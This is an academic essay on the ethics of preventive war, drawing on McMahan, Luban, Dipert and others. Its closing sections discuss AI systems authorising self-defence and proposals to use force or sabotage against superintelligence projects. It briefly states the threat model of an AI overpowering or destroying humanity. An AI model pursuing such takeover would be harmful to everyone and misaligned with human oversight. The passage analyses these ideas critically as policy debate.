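Whether a preventive strike is justified can depend heavily on how many of the people it kills are liable. In an invented example, a strike would kill 10,000 soldiers to prevent an invasion that would kill 50,000 people. The invasion has only a 40 per cent chance of happening, and the strike has a 75 per cent chance of preventing it, so the strike would save 15,000 lives on average. If none of the soldiers is liable, saving 15,000 lives is a weak justification for intentionally killing 10,000 people, even before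 counting anyone who would die in a war the strike might start. If 9,000 are liable, the lesser-evil argument has to justify killing only the other 1,000, which it easily does. Killing the 9,000 must still be proportionate to each soldier's responsibility, which is a demanding test if that responsibility is slight.

If the invasion were certain, the strike would save 37,500 lives on average, and some people would think that enough to justify it even if no soldier were liable. But McMahan assumes that real forecasts are much more speculative. He concludes that, without liability, only preventing nearly apocalyptic harm would clearly outweigh the certain killing that a preventive war involves.

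McMahan's later account depends on treating the deaths of non-liable soldiers as a side effect, which is surprising, since the bombs are aimed at them as much as at anyone else. He defends this with the case of a pilot who is about to bomb troops on their way to besiege his capital. The troops have a few civilian hostages with them, whose deaths would be a proportionate side effect. When the pilot circles back, the troops have dressed the hostages in uniform, so he can no longer tell them apart. McMahan argues that the pilot's intentions have not changed and that he may still drop the bombs. In the same way, an attacker has no reason to want the death of a soldier who would have refused to fight. This is convincing when such soldiers are few. But if half the soldiers in a barracks would have retired before the war, the attacker would be killing them to be sure of reaching the others, and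 it is much less natural to call their deaths a side effect.

### When preventive war could be justified

In 2006 McMahan concluded that preventive war could be just in principle, but that a government could rarely meet the burden of justifying one. He later took a more permissive view, on which most of the soldiers are liable when his three conditions hold, and a lesser-evil argument has to justify harming only the rest. The government must still know that the other side has decided on an unjust war and that its soldiers will obey. He thinks that spies can sometimes provide evidence of the decision, and that history and psychology provide evidence that the soldiers will obey. He adds that if people came to believe that fighting in an unjust war is wrong, more soldiers might refuse, which would weaken the case for attacking them in advance.

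McMahan's most persuasive example is also the one closest to an attack. Writing while the Syrian army was killing protesters, he imagined learning one evening that President Assad had ordered a particular unit to attack neighbourhoods in Hama, and that the unit would receive the order in the morning. He thinks it would be permissible to attack the soldiers during the night if nobody could stop them once the assault began. In this case Assad has made his decision, the unit is known, and hardly any of its soldiers will leave the army before morning. Each of those facts would be less certain if the attack were a year away. McMahan does not require imminence, but the people who meet his conditions are much easier to identify when an attack is near.

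A government can also reduce the problem by aiming at weapons. McMahan thought the case for Israel's bombing of Osirak was very strong, largely because he believed it had killed nobody. Most accounts report that ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died, so even that strike did not avoid the problem entirely.

This reasoning may seem to reward the worst governments. The leaders who plot a war are the most liable people in the country, but they are usually out of reach, and they can fill their barracks with conscripts, whose liability is low. The more ruthlessly they conscript, the stronger the case against a preventive strike becomes. Their neighbours must then wait, and lose lives by waiting, because the plotters have put less guilty people in front of themselves.

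One answer is to attack the leaders. McMahan thinks this is usually impractical and likely to undermine the useful convention against assassination. He also supposes that the leaders may have successors in waiting who know of the plan but sincerely believe that their country is the one under threat. Killing the leaders would seem to prove the successors right, and they would go to war believing that they were defending themselves. American and Israeli forces killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day of the 2026 war, and the fighting continued.

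Conscription protects the plotters less than the complaint suggests. Most conscripts bear some liability on McMahan's account, and a lesser-evil argument can justify killing those who bear none if the danger is grave enough. Once the invasion begins, the defenders may fight whoever crosses the border. Conscription therefore protects the plotters only from an early strike, and only when the expected harm is serious but not enormous.

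That gain is real, and innocent people on the other side may die because of it. But many of the conscripts whom the complaint treats as part of the plotters' defences are victims of the same government. McMahan's reason for making the person who created a threat bear the harm does not justify making a conscript in his army bear it. On Rousseau's view that wars are fought between states, not individuals, the conscript would be liable merely as a member of his state, but McMahan points out that every civilian would then be liable too.

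### Predicted attackers and uninvolved people

Even a conscript is a target because of something about him. The attacker claims that the conscript allowed the army to take him, that he would obey an order to attack, and that the order will come. If these claims are true, the conscript has a weaker complaint against the strike than a stranger would have. The five-year-old with the dangerous genes has done nothing, but the people who lock him up are still acting on a prediction about his own conduct.

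Suppose that the government bombs a store of chemical weapons, and that the wind may carry the gas to a village. The villagers are not going to attack anyone, and the government does not predict that they will, so it cannot justify the risk as defence against them. In one respect the risk is easier to justify than killing soldiers, because the harm is unintended and may never happen. If each of 10,000 villagers has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying, the bombing would kill ten of them on average, and it might save thousands. But the villagers are not liable to be harmed, which leaves their complaint undiminished, so the justification must rest entirely on the size of the benefit and the smallness of the risk.

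A preventive war on weak evidence combines both wrongs, because it harms soldiers for something they will probably never do and endangers everyone who lives near them. Vergara argues that attacking a state because there is a 10 per cent chance that it will invade breaks the ordinary duty not to act riskily, as drunk driving does even when the driver hits no one. Neither a government that endangers bystanders nor a developer whose AI system might harm people everywhere can justify the risk by pointing to what the people at risk have done or are about to do.

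## Relaxing imminence for catastrophic threats

McMahan thought that preventing nearly apocalyptic harm could justify a preventive war even if none of the people it killed were liable. Most people who want to relax the imminence requirement have harm on that scale in mind, usually from nuclear or biological weapons. The best-known official statement of their case is the US National Security Strategy of September 2002, which the Bush administration published a year after the 11 September attacks and six months before it invaded Iraq.

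In the strategy, the administration acknowledged that lawyers had often made pre-emption depend on an imminent threat, such as a visible mobilisation of armies. It wanted to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to enemies who would never mobilise. It reasoned that terrorists and rogue states knew they would lose a conventional war, so they might turn to weapons of mass destruction, which they could hide and use without warning. The administration called its policy pre-emption and presented it as a development of existing law. President Bush was more open about its novelty in his State of the Union address of January 2003, quoted in Clough and Stiltner's *On the Importance of a Drawn Sword* (2007). He rejected the advice to wait for an imminent threat and asked since when "terrorists and tyrants" had announced their intentions.

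The strategy combines three arguments, one about expected harm, one about a last opportunity to act, and one about enemies who cannot be deterred. A government can accept any one of them without accepting the others.

### Expected harm

The argument from expected harm runs as follows:

1. The seriousness of a danger is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do.
2. A small chance of a vast loss can therefore be worse than a likely small loss.
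3. A hostile state with nuclear weapons poses a small chance of a vast loss.
4. A strike now would do less harm than it prevents on average.
5. The threatened state may therefore strike, although no attack is imminent.

For example, a one-in-20 chance of losing a million lives is an expected loss of 50,000 lives, while a four-in-five chance of a border war that would kill 40,000 people is an expected loss of 32,000. Neither calculation includes the date of the attack, so a government that reasons this way considers imminence only as evidence of how probable the attack is.

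Posner and Sykes (2004), in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, modelled a state's decision to use force against a rogue state and concluded that, under certain conditions, the law should perhaps allow self-defence before a threat is imminent. A law review article, *The "Bush doctrine"*, similarly criticises the UN Charter for aiming at no violence at all, even where some force now would prevent greater harm later.

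The weak point in the case for relaxing imminence is the claim that a strike would do less harm than waiting. Like waiting, a strike carries a small chance of a vast loss, because it may start a larger war or convince other governments that they need nuclear weapons. A government that compares the worst result of waiting with the most likely result of striking will nearly always decide to strike. Stephen Nathanson, in an essay that Chatterjee summarises in *The Ethics of Preventive War*, thinks that crude comparisons of best and worst cases are persuasive despite their obvious defects, and that this makes preventive war a dangerous option to have available. Nobody can reliably tell a one-in-20 chance of nuclear attack from a one-in-200 chance, yet if an attack would kill a million people, the expected loss is 50,000 lives in the first case and 5,000 in the second.

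### Last opportunity

Dipert imagines a neighbour who has attacked your family before and has sworn to do it again. The police will not help. You learn from a delivery man that the neighbour is about to receive a weapon, perhaps a mortar, against which you have no defence. It will arrive in a week, but your own means of stopping him will be largely useless after tomorrow. Dipert thinks you may attack him today. The argument has these steps:

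1. The enemy will attack unless somebody stops it.
2. After a certain date, stopping the attack will be impossible or far more costly.
3. That date will come before the attack is imminent.
4. Nothing short of force will remove the danger by then.
5. The defender may therefore use force before that date.

This argument is persuasive in the neighbour's case mainly because Dipert stipulates that the neighbour will attack. Governments usually lack that certainty. They may have excellent evidence that a rival is moving its laboratories under a mountain but very little about what it will do with a weapon. Having little time left to act makes the decision urgent, but it does not make an attack more likely.

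Clough and Stiltner therefore reject the harm that delay could cause as a separate reason for war. They would let a government consider it only after establishing that an attack is viable and imminent. Their example is the period just after the Second World War, when the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union was developing its own. American planners drew up an "atomic blitz" to strike first. The opportunity really was disappearing, and waiting left the United States far more vulnerable, since the Soviet Union became able to destroy American cities, though it never attacked them. Dipert adds that President Eisenhower quickly rejected an attack in 1953, the year Dipert gives for the Soviet hydrogen bomb, though mainly because a single attack seemed unlikely to remove the threat permanently.

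### Enemies whom nothing deters

During the Cold War each side expected the other to hold back for fear of retaliation. The third argument is about enemies who would not:

1. A state can afford to wait for an imminent attack if fear of retaliation normally restrains its enemies.
2. Some enemies do not fear retaliation.
3. These enemies may obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them without visible preparation.
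4. A state may therefore act against them before an attack is imminent.

The argument is strongest against terrorist groups, which may have no territory to lose and members who are willing to die. It is much weaker against governments. Record, in *Nuclear Deterrence, Preventive War, and Counterproliferation*, points out that rogue states have assets an enemy could destroy, and that none has ever used weapons of mass destruction against an enemy able to retaliate in kind. Saddam Hussein's Iraq, for example, used poison gas on Iranian troops and Kurdish villagers in the 1980s, but in 1991 it put only conventional warheads on the missiles it fired at Israel.

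Officials also have a poor record of identifying undeterrable enemies. According to Dipert, Eisenhower was almost alone among his advisers in believing that the Soviet Union could be deterred, and he was right. Dipert still worries about small nuclear powers with ideological leaders. He thinks that if a state promised never to strike first, such enemies could safely prepare until they attacked. But a state that gives up preventive war can still threaten retaliation, build defences and act once an attack is imminent, so its enemies would not be as safe as he suggests.

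A government might combine the arguments by claiming that a rogue state will give its weapons to terrorists. The combined argument depends crucially on how likely the state is to do so, and a government can easily exaggerate that likelihood by treating the state's hostility as recklessness.

### Iraq as a test

The Bush administration used all three arguments about Iraq. In a speech in Cincinnati in October 2002, Bush warned against waiting for final proof that might come in the form of a mushroom cloud. UN inspectors returned to Iraq the following month. In early March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began within two weeks.

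Afterwards the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country for weapons. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of the kind the administration had described and had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam had wanted to recover the ability to make such weapons once international sanctions ended.

The report undermines all three arguments as the administration applied them. The expected harm was far smaller than officials had said. The last opportunity had not arrived, because sanctions and inspections were still holding Iraq back. Saddam's decision to give up weapons under pressure is evidence that pressure influenced him. His wish to rearm later gives the war's defenders some support, but it is a better reason to maintain sanctions than to invade.

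One may reply that the administration had to act on what it knew in 2003. Dipert notes that being wrong does not by itself show that a belief was unreasonable, and he thinks it was highly rational to believe that Iraq had chemical weapons. But he is not convinced that chemical weapons alone posed enough of a threat to justify war, and he thinks the evidence about nuclear and biological weapons almost certainly fell short. William Galston, a political theorist whom Clough and Stiltner quote, reached a similar conclusion before the invasion, judging it improbable that Iraq had nuclear weapons it could pass on and seeing no severe harm in trying other methods. So the main mistakes were avoidable, at least for people who were not already inclined to go to war.

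### Whether a general permission would cause more wars

A rule that allowed preventive war might do more harm than good even if every government reasoned more carefully than the Bush administration did. Luban (2004), in *Preventive War*, develops this objection from Walzer's worry about "innumerable and fruitless" wars. Luban, a philosopher of law, accepts that a state's security is worth defending and that fighting now is sometimes better than fighting later, but he objects to letting states in general go to war for those reasons. Since states often ignore the morality of war, he judges a rule by asking what would happen if most states followed it most of the time.

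A general permission for preventive war would make many more wars legitimate. Henry Kissinger warned of this in August 2002, using the example of India and Pakistan, as Ferzan also did. Luban adds North Korea and Japan, Ethiopia and Eritrea, Congo and Rwanda, and several other pairs. These wars would also depend on forecasts, which are the judgements that governments make worst. Reasonable people disagree about what a rival will do in five years, frightened people judge it badly, and the rival's own leaders may not know. Once a preventive war has begun, nobody will learn whether the forecast was correct.

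The permission would also create new threats. If a state may attack its neighbour whenever it expects the neighbour to become dangerous, that state is already a danger to the neighbour, whatever it intends, and the neighbour has a reason to strike first. Luban borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's idea that a man may have to shoot his rival in self-defence to stop the rival from shooting him in self-defence. Luban also expects dishonest governments to exaggerate threats, but he gives this less weight because the moral question is whether honest governments may fight preventive wars.

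Lee, in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, describes the same danger in terms of deterrence. Deterrence works only if states that refrain from attacking can expect others to leave them alone, and a state that may be attacked anyway has less reason to refrain. Lee adds that each preventive war makes the next one less shocking and gives aggressors an excuse for their own wars.

Luban admits that nobody can test the claim by experiment, since there are no matched pairs of crises in which one government struck and the other waited. Some indirect evidence comes from *Shaping an Obama Doctrine of Preemptive Force* (Cheng and Valaitis, 2011), which examined attacks by or on the United States over sixty years and found that American military action did not observably reduce the total number of attacks. This weakens the assumption that using force now reduces violence later. But the study covers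 only one unusually powerful country, and it includes all of that country's military action, preventive or not. A government may also use force where it already expects trouble, which would make force look less effective than it is. Luban's conclusion therefore rests mostly on his account of mutual fear, which is convincing because it does not assume that anyone is dishonest or stupid.

### An exception for rogue states

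Supporters of preventive war usually answer with Hitler. If Britain and France had attacked Germany before it finished rearming, they might have prevented the Second World War. Luban accepts much of this, and allows preventive war against a rogue state, which he identifies by four features:

- it is militaristic;
- its ideology favours violence;
- it has a history of violence that bears out the ideology;
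- it is building up the capacity to threaten other states.

He thinks that such a state is already on course to attack, so its attack is imminent in the sense of being very probable. He suggests a threshold of, say, 80 per cent.

Luban then restricts the exception to the rogue state's potential victims, so third parties may not strike. Iraq under Saddam was a clear example of a rogue state, but the likely targets of its weapons were Iran and perhaps Israel, so at most those two countries could have had a right to attack it. The threat must also be of an armed attack on people's basic rights. If a threat to prosperity were enough, Japan could have justified Pearl Harbor, since the American navy could cut off its imports. The exception covers a state that would give terrorists weapons of mass destruction, but Luban hesitates to extend it to states that merely fail to suppress terrorists, because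 the United States could then have invaded Russia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

Luban also does not let a government reach the 80 per cent threshold by adding up the risk over many years. If a rival has a 10 per cent chance of attacking in any one year, the chance that it will not attack for *N* years is 0.9^*N*. This falls to 20 per cent after a little over 15 years, so the chance of an attack by then is 80 per cent. Yet a rival with a 10 per cent chance of attacking this year probably has no intention of doing so. The high total mostly reflects the possibility of accidents and changes of mind, and Luban does not think a state may go to war over those. The state needs evidence about this enemy's history, policies and intentions. Evidence that Saddam was trying to get nuclear weapons and would pass them to terrorists could have been enough, but a worry that one of his successors might do so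 would not have been.

The example of Hitler is less helpful than it seems. Luban thinks the time to attack Germany was probably 1935 or 1936, because by 1938 Britain was too weak to win quickly. But he also quotes a 1937 book in which Churchill still thought Hitler might turn out to be one of the great figures who enrich history. If Churchill was undecided in 1937, a test that depends on recognising a rogue state early enough to defeat it easily will often fail in practice.

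The rule that only the victim may strike is also awkward. A small country next to a rogue state may be the least able to stop it, while a strong ally could do so easily. Under ordinary self-defence, the ally may help. Luban's restriction keeps the number of permitted wars low, but partly by leaving the weakest victims without help until they are attacked.

Shue (2005) treats Luban as largely defending the Bush policy, and asks whether such a policy makes the world safer for the United States. That reading is a little unfair to Luban, whose exception would probably not have covered the invasion of Iraq. Lee gives a better reason to doubt such exceptions, arguing that rules about force often succeed because they draw bright lines, as a ban on striking first does. To decide that a rival is a rogue state, a government has to make the same contested and biased judgements that led Luban to reject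 the general permission.

### Penalties for both sides

Another approach is to make governments pay for bad judgements. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane would permit preventive force only within institutions designed to do this. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they propose a contract between the states that want to act and the states that may oppose them. It would work in four steps:

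1. The states that want to use force present their evidence to the Security Council beforehand.
2. Supporters and opponents accept that they will answer for their positions later.
3. After the war, an impartial body examines whether the decision was justified.
4. If it was not, the supporters face sanctions. If it was, the opponents do.

If the Council refused, the supporters could take their case to a coalition of democratic states, where they would still be accountable.

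The plan is attractive after Iraq because officials who expected a penalty for exaggerating would have had a reason to check their claims. Russia and France would also have had to consider the consequences of being wrong, which countries normally avoid when they use a veto. Buchanan and Keohane want to protect vulnerable countries from unjustified attack without ignoring the risks of inaction, and they treat both kinds of mistake alike.

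The impartial body could establish whether a country had weapons, which was enough to discredit the case for invading Iraq, but not whether a country that had them would have used them. If investigators found a nearly finished bomb, they would probably rule for the war's supporters and punish its opponents, although the opponents may have been right that deterrence would have worked. States would learn that opposing a war is risky whenever the target has weapons, and the institution might then encourage the wars it was meant to restrain.

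Lee doubts that procedures of this kind can justify preventive war, because governments would still be making controversial judgements under strong pressure to reach a particular answer. Clough and Stiltner are more hopeful about institutions but would give states less freedom. They would let a credible international body decide to stop a weapons programme before it became an imminent threat, provided that the body policed arms agreements even-handedly. They think the Security Council badly needs reform but would leave such decisions to it even now, accepting that vetoes will block some interventions for bad reasons. They would not allow a group of democracies to act after the Council had refused.

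According to Chatterjee, Michael Blake holds that a preventive war may be morally justified, but that a legal ban on fighting one unilaterally can still be right because it makes states put their evidence before an impartial international community. This seems more realistic than a contract that powerful states would have little reason to sign. It leaves open what a government should do when it is right about a threat and the international community does not believe it.

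### Nineteen false alarms

An invented example shows how much mistaken forecasts matter. Suppose there are 100 suspected weapons programmes around the world, five of which will lead to attacks that kill a million people each if nobody intervenes. Intelligence services flag 90 per cent of the dangerous programmes, but also 20 per cent of the harmless ones. Governments strike every flagged programme.

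If five of 100 programmes would lead to an attack, and intelligence services flag 90 per cent of those five and 20 per cent of the harmless ones, then striking every flagged programme means 23.5 strikes on average, 4.5 on dangerous programmes and 19 on harmless ones. About four in five strikes therefore hit a country that was never going to attack, because harmless programmes are so much more common. A president who hears that the services catch 90 per cent of future attackers may easily conclude that a flagged programme is 90 per cent likely to lead to an attack, when the likelihood is 19 per cent.

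The policy can still save lives. If every strike on a dangerous programme succeeds, the strikes prevent 4.5 million deaths. If each strike kills 50,000 people, they cause about 1.2 million deaths and save about 3.3 million lives on balance. If each kills 200,000, they cause 4.7 million deaths, 200,000 more than they prevent. Deaths caused and prevented are equal at roughly 191,000 deaths per strike. A single air raid may kill far fewer people than that, but an invasion and a long occupation can kill more.

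Small changes to the assumptions alter the result a great deal.

| Assumption | Strikes | Net lives saved at 50,000 deaths per strike | Net lives saved at 200,000 deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 23.5 | 3.3 million | −0.2 million |
| Only one programme in 100 is dangerous | 20.7 | −0.1 million | −3.2 million |
| Strikes prevent only half the attacks they target | 23.5 | 1.1 million | −2.5 million |
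| The policy provokes four attacks that would not have happened | 23.5 | −0.7 million | −4.2 million |
| Governments wait until false alarms fall to 5 per cent | 9.25 | 4.0 million | 2.7 million |

The result depends heavily on the number of dangerous programmes, which is the figure governments know least about. The fourth row reflects Luban's objection, since he expects that permitting strikes would make peaceful rivals afraid. The last row assumes that a state can wait and still be able to strike later. Where that is true, waiting improves the result more than striking at once, because better intelligence prevents three-quarters of the mistaken strikes.

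The table compares striking only with doing nothing, but inspections, sanctions and deterrence may stop some attacks without killing many people. If they stopped three of the five, two million people would die without any strikes, against about 1.7 million if governments carried out strikes that killed 50,000 people each. The advantage of striking would fall from 3.3 million lives to about 300,000.

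The sum also gives every death the same weight, whoever dies. At 50,000 deaths per strike, 950,000 of the dead would be in the 19 countries that were never going to attack. On McMahan's account, hardly any of them could be liable to be killed, because their countries were not going to wage an unjust war. A lesser-evil justification would have to show that the lives saved greatly outweigh the deaths, which is much harder when governments save only 300,000 more lives than inspectors would.

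The example also treats each mistake as independent, but intelligence services share sources and assumptions, so they may all be wrong about the same country. A service that knows its government wants a war may also flag more harmless programmes than usual.

### How certain a government must be

Dipert thinks a government can justify some preventive wars if its evidence is good enough. As a rough guide, he says that the justification for striking first grows with the product of the probability of an attack, the harm it would do and the danger of waiting. This resembles the expected-harm argument, but each factor must also pass a minimum, so a terrible but improbable attack does not qualify. The evidence must be "all but certain", and the government must have good reason to trust that kind of evidence because the same sources have usually been right before.

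He compares this to wars before modern communications, when a government often learned of an attack on a distant province from a letter that someone could have forged. He argues that if such a letter could justify war, a modern government with satellites and intercepted messages may act on an equally good forecast. The comparison is flawed because a government that doubted a letter could send someone to check whether the attack had happened, but it cannot check a decision that the enemy has not yet made.

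Dipert gives international opinion an unusual role, as a test of a government's case for war. He does not think the Security Council's approval can make a war right. But if a government cannot persuade like-minded countries, especially those with their own intelligence services, that is evidence that its case is weak. He thought the Iraq war probably passed this test because Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland supported it, even though France, Germany and Mexico opposed it. This seems generous, because allies that accept the same intelligence add little to it and may support a war for reasons other than the evidence.

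He also challenges the claim that permitting preventive war would increase destruction. He ran computer simulations in which two players repeatedly choose whether to attack or hold back. Some players mostly copied the opponent's last move. Others also tried to strike before an attack, but sometimes struck an opponent that was not going to attack. The preventive players often did better, and with some settings the total destruction was lower for both sides. Total destruction rose when much more than 10 per cent of preventive attacks were mistaken.

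The simulations do not refute Luban, because they involve only two players, so no third state can copy a preventive war or use it as a pretext. They also tell the preventive player what its opponent is about to do, with a set error rate, and governments lack that knowledge. Dipert admits that the results depend heavily on the numbers he chose and do not prove that preventive war would work in reality. His 10 per cent limit on mistaken strikes would rule out the policy in the invented example, where 81 per cent of strikes are mistaken. To meet the limit, intelligence services could wrongly flag only about one harmless programme in 190, instead of one in five.

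The Christian ethicists Clough and Stiltner think no such adjustment is needed. They defend the limit that Grotius set in 1625, under which a state must be morally certain of both its neighbour's power and its intention to attack. Grotius did not allow war against a neighbour for building a fortress on its own land, and recommended building another fortress in reply. He observed that delay leaves time for remedies and accidents, and that human life never offers complete security. Clough and Stiltner add that trying to remove every danger is a moral failing, because it treats fear as a sufficient reason to kill.

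Dipert also cites Grotius in support, reading him as permitting preventive war when an attack is morally certain. There is some basis for this reading and for the one on which Grotius requires immediate danger. When discussing individuals who kill in self-defence, Grotius wrote that the danger must be immediate. In his passage on a neighbouring power, he required certainty about its power and intention and did not mention time. But he demanded so much certainty that the two readings would rarely lead to different judgements about a real war.

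Nuclear weapons are the obvious challenge to an imminence requirement that dates from the seventeenth century. Jean Bethke Elshtain, in an essay that Chatterjee summarises, thinks that dire emergencies involving terrorists and dangerous regimes require a broader idea of imminence. Clough and Stiltner reply that more destructive weapons should change how states arm themselves, negotiate and treat their neighbours, but not when they may attack. If nuclear weapons lowered the standard, every state that had them would become a legitimate target for every state that feared them.

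This reply works best between countries of similar strength, which all gain if none of them attacks early. Clough and Stiltner note that a dominant power has less to gain from restraint, because it can strike others with little fear of retaliation. They answer that dominance may not last, and that the United States could not expect to keep a right of preventive war for itself. This gives a farsighted government a reason for restraint, but it may not persuade a government that expects to remain dominant.

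### Prediction by machine

If the problem is bad forecasting, better forecasting might justify a looser rule. Grimal and Pollard's *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* argues that AI systems should be able to authorise lawful self-defence against a grave threat that is not yet imminent. Current law makes this difficult, because a state can hardly claim that force is its last resort years before an attack. Grimal and Pollard suggest that a machine could apply the last-resort test to the time of the future attack. A system running in 2021 would work out every move up to an attack in 2029, conclude that force would by then be the last resort, and act earlier if this would do less harm. They compare it to a chess engine that calculates a whole game and sometimes chooses moves that no human understands. They would also require the machine to consider what happens after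 the war.

One opposing legal view is that AI makes little difference here, because the law on resorting to force does not depend on whether a person or a machine made the decision. The chess comparison also has problems, because chess players can see the whole board and play by fixed rules. A government can hide its forces, replace its leaders or change its mind, and it may do so because it learns that a machine has predicted its attack.

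Forecasting will quite likely improve somewhat, and in the invented example any fall in false alarms would save lives. But a forecasting system would have to meet Dipert's demand for a record of success on the same kind of question. Only one country has ever used nuclear weapons in war, so there are almost no cases on which to train a system to predict a nuclear attack, or to check that it wrongly flags only one harmless programme in 190. A state that struck after every warning would also destroy the evidence of the system's mistakes, because nobody could then observe what the other country would have done.

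## Preventive force against AI projects

Some writers fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, and would let states use force to stop anyone from building it. No such AI exists yet, so force against a project to build it is preventive on almost any definition. Two proposals from 2025 defend such force: a draft treaty that would make it lawful, and a theory of deterrence in which rival states would sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects.

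### A treaty that permits force

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. A draft treaty accompanies the book. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a closely related version with a commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work.

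They argue that developers do not write an AI system's behaviour by hand. An automated training process sets billions of numerical weights, and nobody can adjust these weights to give the system a chosen goal. They fear that a system able to overpower humanity might do so to stop people from building competitors, or might destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing something else.

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt, which could last for decades. Parties would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also ban research that makes general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as much computation.

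*Article XII* of the draft published with the book covers what states may do when someone breaks the ban. The drafters invoke Article 51 of the UN Charter and write that "self-defence may require pre-emptive actions" because the threat is so large and fast. A state may take "protective actions", from cyber operations to military strikes on AI hardware, on these conditions:

- It has credible evidence that a state or other actor is conducting, or "imminently intends to conduct", activities aimed at superintelligence that break the treaty.
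- The action is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies and other urgent cases, the state must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.
- It does not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime.
- It explains its purpose and targets in public and stops once the threat has gone.

Other parties are not allowed to retaliate against a preventive action. An Executive Council reviews the action afterwards and can respond if it was unnecessary, disproportionate or poorly targeted. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the Council's first members are the United States and China. They are also the parties most able to carry out such an action, so either could be reviewing its own action.

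In the first condition, "imminently" describes the start of the project, not the harm, so a state could strike a project that was about to begin even if nobody would be in danger for years.

### Whether building superintelligence is an attack

Article 51 permits self-defence against an armed attack, and training a superintelligent system is hard to classify as one. A company that trains such a system probably wants to sell it, and its government may sincerely think it safe. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the company will accidentally kill everyone, including its own staff.

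A literal reader of Article 51 would therefore reject this use of self-defence, and so would a lawyer who accepts only pre-emptive force. Contextual imminence comes closer to allowing it, because it takes into account how grave the harm is and whether there will be another chance to prevent it. But O'Meara and Lubell both require an identifiable attack, and even Oakley requires an attack, a threat of one or something tantamount to one. The drafters could meet these requirements only by treating the creation of superintelligence as an attack. Steinhoff's slow-acting ray gun gives this idea some support. If switching on a system made everyone's death certain, switching it on might be the attack, however long the deaths took. But a state that strikes when a project is about to begin acts long before that point, while the developers can still stop.

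The International Court of Justice's 1997 judgment on a dam dispute between Hungary and Slovakia may be a closer precedent, since it concerned an environmental danger that nobody intended. But Hungary was trying to excuse its withdrawal from the joint project, which is much less serious than bombing another country, and the Court had in mind a peril that was certain and inevitable.

States that join the treaty agree in advance to accept such actions against themselves, which weakens any later complaint. The article also covers states that have not joined. A treaty normally binds only its parties, and the UN Charter prevails over other treaties that conflict with it, so the parties could not create a new right to attack outsiders. The Security Council could authorise the force, but the article does not require its approval.

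### The case for acting early

The drafters rely on two of the arguments for relaxing imminence, one of which is expected harm. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, which they call unacceptable. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of about 800 million lives. Proportionality hardly restrains a government that uses this figure, because almost any strike would do less harm.

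But a strike removes only the part of the risk that its target adds. The same commentary estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Suppose, for illustration, that destroying one project lowers the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, which would save eight million lives on average. If the strike also has a one-in-100 chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people, it would kill ten million on average. The expected-harm argument is much stronger if everyone else is observing the halt, since the target may then account for most of the remaining risk.

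Luban wanted a probability of about 80 per cent, based on an enemy's history and policies, and Dipert wanted sources with a good record, but estimates of extinction from AI are judgements about something that has never happened. In a 2023 survey that the commentary cites, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Yudkowsky and Soares's view would meet Luban's threshold, but most of the estimates in the commentary are far lower.

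The other argument is that a state must act before its last opportunity passes. Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains a dangerous system, because governments would otherwise have to police how people use it as well as who trains the next one. They also estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a violator would need only one twenty-seventh as much after three years, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller groups of chips. These are good reasons to agree on a halt soon, but weaker reasons to bomb a particular project, because they apply equally to harmless ones.

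A strike on a data centre could kill technicians, guards and cleaners, and harm people who depend on its services. The drafters ask states to minimise such harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is a weak protection. On McMahan's account, a senior researcher who knows the danger and carries on could be liable even with good intentions. Scher and colleagues go further, suggesting in a footnote that parties might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A researcher with good grounds for thinking the system safe would be at most minimally responsible, in Bazargan's sense, and the cleaner is not liable at all. Only a lesser-evil argument could justify killing the cleaner, and that argument depends heavily on whether the strike would lower the risk.

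### Deterrence by sabotage

The other proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that a state will sabotage a rival's project if the rival seems about to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, and that fear of sabotage will discourage such attempts. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear standoff. The sabotage could range from covert interference to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

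The claimed attack is the rival's bid for dominance. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes the argument that "survival is threatened" whether the rival loses control of its system or keeps control and becomes overwhelmingly powerful. The first possibility is the accident that the treaty's drafters fear. The second is close to Vattel's case of a neighbour whose power is growing, and Walzer's objection to Vattel applies to it, because overtaking a country is not the same as preparing to attack it. A threatened government might answer that such a powerful rival would never need to fight, which may be true, but a state could have said the same about many rising powers.

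Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the last-opportunity argument, since a state could no longer resist a rival that already had a monopoly. Their plan works only if governments fear sabotage, so they do not need the argument that some enemies cannot be deterred. The plan's main moral advantage over preventive war is that nobody has to carry out the threat if it succeeds.

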